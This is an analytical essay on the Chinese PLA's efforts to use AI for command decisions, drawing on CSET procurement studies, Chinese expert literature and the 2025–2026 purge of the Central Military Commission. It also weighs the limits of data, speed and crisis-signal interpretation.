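Zhu comes closer to Kania's forecast, but how close depends on which decisions he would automate. Letting software choose which gun fires at which drone is common sense in a fast battle, but very different from letting it order an invasion. His wording was translated from Chinese into English and then Ukrainian, so it can't settle which he meant. InternetUA's longer account adds that Zhu considers cognitive warfare, which targets how people think, central to advanced combat power. He wants AI to help the PLA outpace an opponent in psychological warfare as well as in command, which is the older, broad idea of information dominance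 pursued with faster tools.

### The purge and the bet on machines

The PLA has stressed the importance of experienced commanders while losing many of its own. After the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli in January 2026, five of the six members Xi appointed to the CMC in 2022 were gone. In August, Lim counted only two people on the commission: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. The post of chief of the Joint Staff Department was vacant for the first time since the Cultural Revolution.

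Lim sees Xi's distrust of his commanders behind both the purge and the pursuit of AI: Xi removes those he does not trust and hopes that machines can make up for them. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, similarly suggests that continued corruption among senior officers could lead the Party to seek AI-enabled command to get around potential disloyalty. Kania had noticed well before this purge that AI attracts leaders with unreliable personnel.

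The purge may have strengthened that motive, but the PLA's interest in AI for command predates it, going back at least to Liu Zhong's work in 2006. Lim also argues that the leadership is imposing AI on a military whose newspaper, the PLA Daily, rejects it as a substitute for commanders. This is hard to square with Lim's own point that the paper prints nothing without authorization, because Xi chairs the commission that owns it. But the leadership's and the newspaper's positions may not conflict, since an inexperienced general could rely on software for every option and still sign the order.

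The argument about data is stronger. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report that everything is going well. The CMC evidently knows about the problem, since it warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" in its disciplinary regulations of late 2025. Lim points out that such reports could also mislead AI. If a battalion claims that all 30 of its launchers work when only 18 do, a planning system will assign it more targets than it can hit.

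Systems that depend mainly on sensors, such as those for tracking submarines, are much less exposed. The PLA Daily often discusses the quality of data for AI, and it mentioned fabricated data 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. But Lim found no article connecting the purge to false reports and then to bad military AI. Lim accepts that officers may see the connection but be unable to publish it.

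Lim gives no example of a PLA system that failed for this reason, so the danger remains a plausible inference. If it is real, it would most harm software that relies on readiness, logistics and personnel reports, the kind an inexperienced commander would need most.

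## What CSET's studies show about AI and Chinese military decisions

The PLA needs good data because it expects AI to turn data into decisions. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco and colleagues, says that PLA doctrine treats information dominance as necessary for success in any domain, so the PLA wants AI to analyze the data it gathers. The paper cites the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* and testimony to a US congressional commission for this doctrine. The procurement notices help show whether the PLA is also trying to buy what the doctrine calls for.

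Probasco's team connects information dominance to "multi-domain precision warfare", which the Pentagon describes as the PLA's "core operational concept". The PLA would use AI to help identify weak points in an opponent's network of forces, then hit them with precise strikes from any suitable domain. System destruction warfare aims to paralyze the opponent, and multi-domain precision warfare adds a way to choose targets. If six missile batteries all receive their tracking data through one relay station, software could identify the relay as a target so that the PLA would not have to attack each battery.

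### More than 9,000 requests

Probasco's team examined more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The team identified them in a larger set of procurement documents by combining keyword searches with classification by a large language model. They also used the model to translate the documents into English. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, referring back to the Chinese originals.

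The team's count of 9,000 includes any request that supported AI-enabled or autonomous technology, so it covers virtual reality, data collection and smart manufacturing as well as software for commanders. The researchers did not count requests by military task, because many were vague or covered several tasks at once. Any emphasis they report is therefore a judgment from their reading. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgment. The requests are no longer online, and the team left out references to individual documents because the material is sensitive.

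The PLA's requests for decision support ranged from strategic forecasting to controlling aircraft. At the strategic level, it wanted software that would collect news, social media posts and business data, display events on a map, and predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. At least one system would help commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". For combat, the PLA wanted tools to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking objects, which are part of the observing and orienting steps of the OODA loop. Only a few were for assessing damage after a strike.

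Probasco and colleagues also saw an effort to counter American strengths at sea and in space. The PLA repeatedly asked for help detecting ships and submarines, and learning what normal traffic and ocean conditions look like so that software could spot anything unusual. It also wanted to work out satellites' orbits and likely capabilities. These requests fit what the PLA would need in a war over Taiwan, where American submarines and satellites could matter a great deal.

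Some of these requests may have had harmless purposes. Predicting currents and fog helps any navy sail safely, and the researchers assumed a military or security purpose partly because the PLA was the buyer. The space requests were short, and the Chinese word for "target" (目标) can mean any object a sensor detects. The researchers acknowledge both problems and say they leaned toward including doubtful space requests. The maritime pattern is more convincing because it appears in many requests, including some that explicitly concern submarines and torpedoes.

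Many RFPs set schedules of only three to six months and offered fairly small budgets. Probasco's team takes this as a sign of prototyping, in which the PLA tries many things cheaply, expects some to fail and learns which ones work. That's a reasonable reading, but a short deadline could also mean that the PLA was buying an existing product. Many RFPs also required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which limited the PLA's choice of suppliers.

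### From a request to a working system

A request is evidence of intent, but it does not show that a working system exists. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot determine how far the PLA has succeeded in adopting the technology.

Contract awards are a step closer to actual use than requests. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), an earlier CSET study by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, draws on 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. It found that the PLA's AI suppliers had become more diverse, which matters because the traditional defense conglomerates have struggled to develop this technology. An award shows that the PLA chose a supplier, but the software could still arrive late or fail. Dividing 2,857 by 9,000 would not give a success rate, because the two figures come from different kinds of document rather than from tracking each request to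 its outcome.

The CSET researchers made stronger claims when writing for a wider audience. In *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul write that their analysis shows "the PLA is delivering". Their example is that the PLA is developing drone swarms that can track targets and coordinate attacks, but that does not show it has fielded them. The February report is the better guide to what the documents can prove. In the essay, the researchers do concede that deploying drones on a contested battlefield is much harder than building them, and that the PLA lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI.

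### What Chinese experts doubted

Chinese specialists had described many of these difficulties before the PLA issued the requests. For his 2024 study, Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, and defense industry engineers and researchers wrote another 16.

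Data was a central worry. Specialists at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA still recorded some information on paper and seldom digitized it. Others pointed out that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so software trained on exercise data might behave differently in a war. Data from real battles would not fully solve the problem, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label correctly, and a program cannot learn to recognize decoys from records that label them as launchers.

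The experts also criticized the quality of Chinese sensors, especially underwater, and feared that communications links could not carry enough data quickly or survive jamming. They thought testing was inadequate because no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter, and China lacked common standards for the tests it could run.

Many did not trust the AI itself. They warned that neural networks could not explain their recommendations, and that an enemy could fool them with inputs designed to cause errors. Some feared that such systems would kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a war. Researchers at Tsinghua University, one of China's leading technical universities, described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy" compared with that of other military powers. Bresnick suspects that this description overstates the gap.

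Bresnick selected the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion. Many of the same authors expected AI to transform warfare and wanted China to pursue it. His searches also paired AI with words such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", which would tend to turn up articles about escalation. Wang and colleagues drew mainly on technical journals such as *Tactical Missile Technology*, which may be why they found little on escalation.

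Bresnick's study is best read as a record of 2020 to 2022, before large language models were widespread. In later RFPs, the PLA tried to fix several of the problems he listed. It asked for software to clean up weak sensor readings, combine data from different sensors and keep networks running under attack, and also sought language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These requests don't prove that the problems are solved, but the PLA may have made progress on them by 2026.

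Wang's team reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 and found that real-world data was still scarce, particularly for underwater operations and air combat. Researchers were trying to compensate with artificial data and methods that learn from small samples. Communications also remained a challenge. Scholars at a PLA Army institute had made some progress on testing by developing a framework for assessing how vulnerable different AI systems are. Newer concerns included "hallucinations", in which an AI model presents invented information as fact.

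In the same study, Wang and colleagues found that army, navy and air force units all reported using AI to manage warehouses. But they found "only conceptual discussions" of using AI to speed up the OODA loop, and no evidence of actual use. Secrecy might explain part of this difference, since a military has less reason to hide a warehouse system than a command system.

Reports published after the articles that Wang's team reviewed suggest further progress. The team cites a Chinese state television program from January 2026 in which researchers tested swarm software on real drones, with one operator reportedly controlling more than 200. The PLA has also reportedly deployed the battalion-level decision agent. Neither report shows how the systems would perform against an enemy who was jamming and deceiving them.

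### Can software make up for weak officers?

Probasco and colleagues suggest that decision support may appeal to the PLA especially because the military does not trust its officers' judgment. In their Foreign Affairs essay, they write more firmly that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command".

The PLA's criticism of its own officers supports the first part of this argument. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. Software that assesses a situation and proposes a deployment would address several of these weaknesses.

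But the requests are weak evidence that distrust of officers is driving the purchases. Probasco's team notes that the United States, Israel and Ukraine have also built AI decision support systems, and any military with more sensor data than its staff can read has a reason to want one. To show that distrust is the motive, an analyst would need documents that say so, or systems designed to take decisions away from officers. Wang and colleagues are more cautious, treating the use of AI to make up for commanders' shortcomings as a possibility to watch.

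The kind of distrust the leaders feel also matters. A planning tool could help a loyal but inexperienced officer, but it would do little to stop a capable officer from disobeying, which is the danger Nouwens had in mind. To prevent disobedience, the leaders would need software that monitors officers or allows the leaders to bypass them.

Decision-support software may not make up for an officer's inexperience. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whom Wang's team quotes, argues that success depends on users who ask the right questions and understand the software's limits. An officer who cannot judge a situation independently will have trouble noticing when the software's assessment is wrong. PLA researchers have proposed standard AI courses and a library of training cases, which suggests that they expect decision support to require better officers. The software could still improve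 routine planning, where mistakes are easier to spot and correct.

### Do more data and more speed produce better decisions?

Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed about 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned intelligentization and 40 discussed its use in military decisions. Many predicted that AI would help commanders decide faster and so win the initiative.

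Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, doubts theories that put too much faith in one technology. In the 1920s, the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet and others argued that bombing alone could break an enemy's will. No country surrendered in the Second World War because of strategic bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and better antiaircraft guns. An opponent of the PLA would adapt too, for example by feeding false data to the PLA's software.

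Several PLA articles in Takagi's survey warned of this danger, noting that deception mixes true and false data and that learning systems find correlations rather than causes. Some argued that AI will still create new forms of war in which the old problems no longer matter, much as cars ended London's problem with horse manure. But cars solved that problem only after they worked well enough to replace horses, so the comparison holds only if AI will work well enough in war, which is the point in dispute. Takagi still takes the PLA's ambition seriously, pointing out that Germany beat France in 1940 with fewer and weaker tanks because it had a better idea of how to use them.

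More data can give a commander a less reliable list of targets. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 ships in a sea are enemy warships. Software that finds all 20 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilian ships will produce about 120 alerts, and only one in six will be a warship. If the search expands to 20,000 ships and finds no more warships, the share falls to one in eleven.

Adding a different kind of data could greatly reduce false alarms. If a second sensor also errs 1 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, requiring both to agree would cut the 100 false alarms in the original search to about one. This is the best argument for the data fusion that the PLA keeps requesting. The argument fails if the enemy builds decoys that fool both sensors, because the sensors' agreement then makes a wrong answer look more certain.

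Speed has a similar limit. Wang and colleagues argue that the AI models of late 2025 were well suited to observing and orienting, but that tactical decisions may require an understanding of physics, causes and risks that those models lacked. Newer models may do better. PLA writers in their study also warn of "information cocoons", in which commanders see only the explanations their software offers. With faster software, commanders would have less reason to look for other explanations.

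If software cuts an analysis from 30 minutes to five, it can still improve the decision, provided the commander uses the 25 minutes saved to question the result. But a doctrine of outpacing the enemy encourages the commander to act sooner instead.

### Misreading a crisis

Probasco and colleagues are particularly concerned about software that interprets world events from public data. In a crisis, governments try to show their intentions by moving ships, issuing statements or calling off exercises. The researchers argue that if Chinese leaders came to rely on AI to read such signals, the United States might have to rethink how it sends them.

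If the United States moved military families out of a base in Japan as a precaution during a dispute over Taiwan, a program that had learned to associate evacuations with war would raise its estimate of an attack. Even if the American ambassador privately assured Beijing that no attack was coming, the program could not take the assurance into account, because it would not appear in the news or on social media. An adviser who knew about the assurance would have to persuade leaders to discount the program's warning.

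Deliberate deception would make this worse. In the Foreign Affairs essay, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul warn that militaries may flood social media with false signals or disrupt commercial satellite imagery to confuse an opponent's AI. A trick meant to hide a few ships could lead the other side's software to report that an invasion had begun. The PLA has requested tools to detect deepfakes as well as tools to make them, which suggests that it sees fake material as a threat.

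Chinese analysts have raised related concerns about nuclear weapons. According to Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, they warn that AI could shorten the time for decisions and produce wrong assessments from poor or biased data. Neither side could easily work out why the other's system had recommended an action, which would make a crisis harder to calm.

CSET has no example of Chinese software misreading a crisis, and its evidence that the PLA wants such tools does not show that leaders would act on their output. Human advisers also misread signals, and a well-designed system might detect a pattern they missed. But serious crises between China and the United States are rare, so engineers have few real cases for training the software or testing it before leaders need it.
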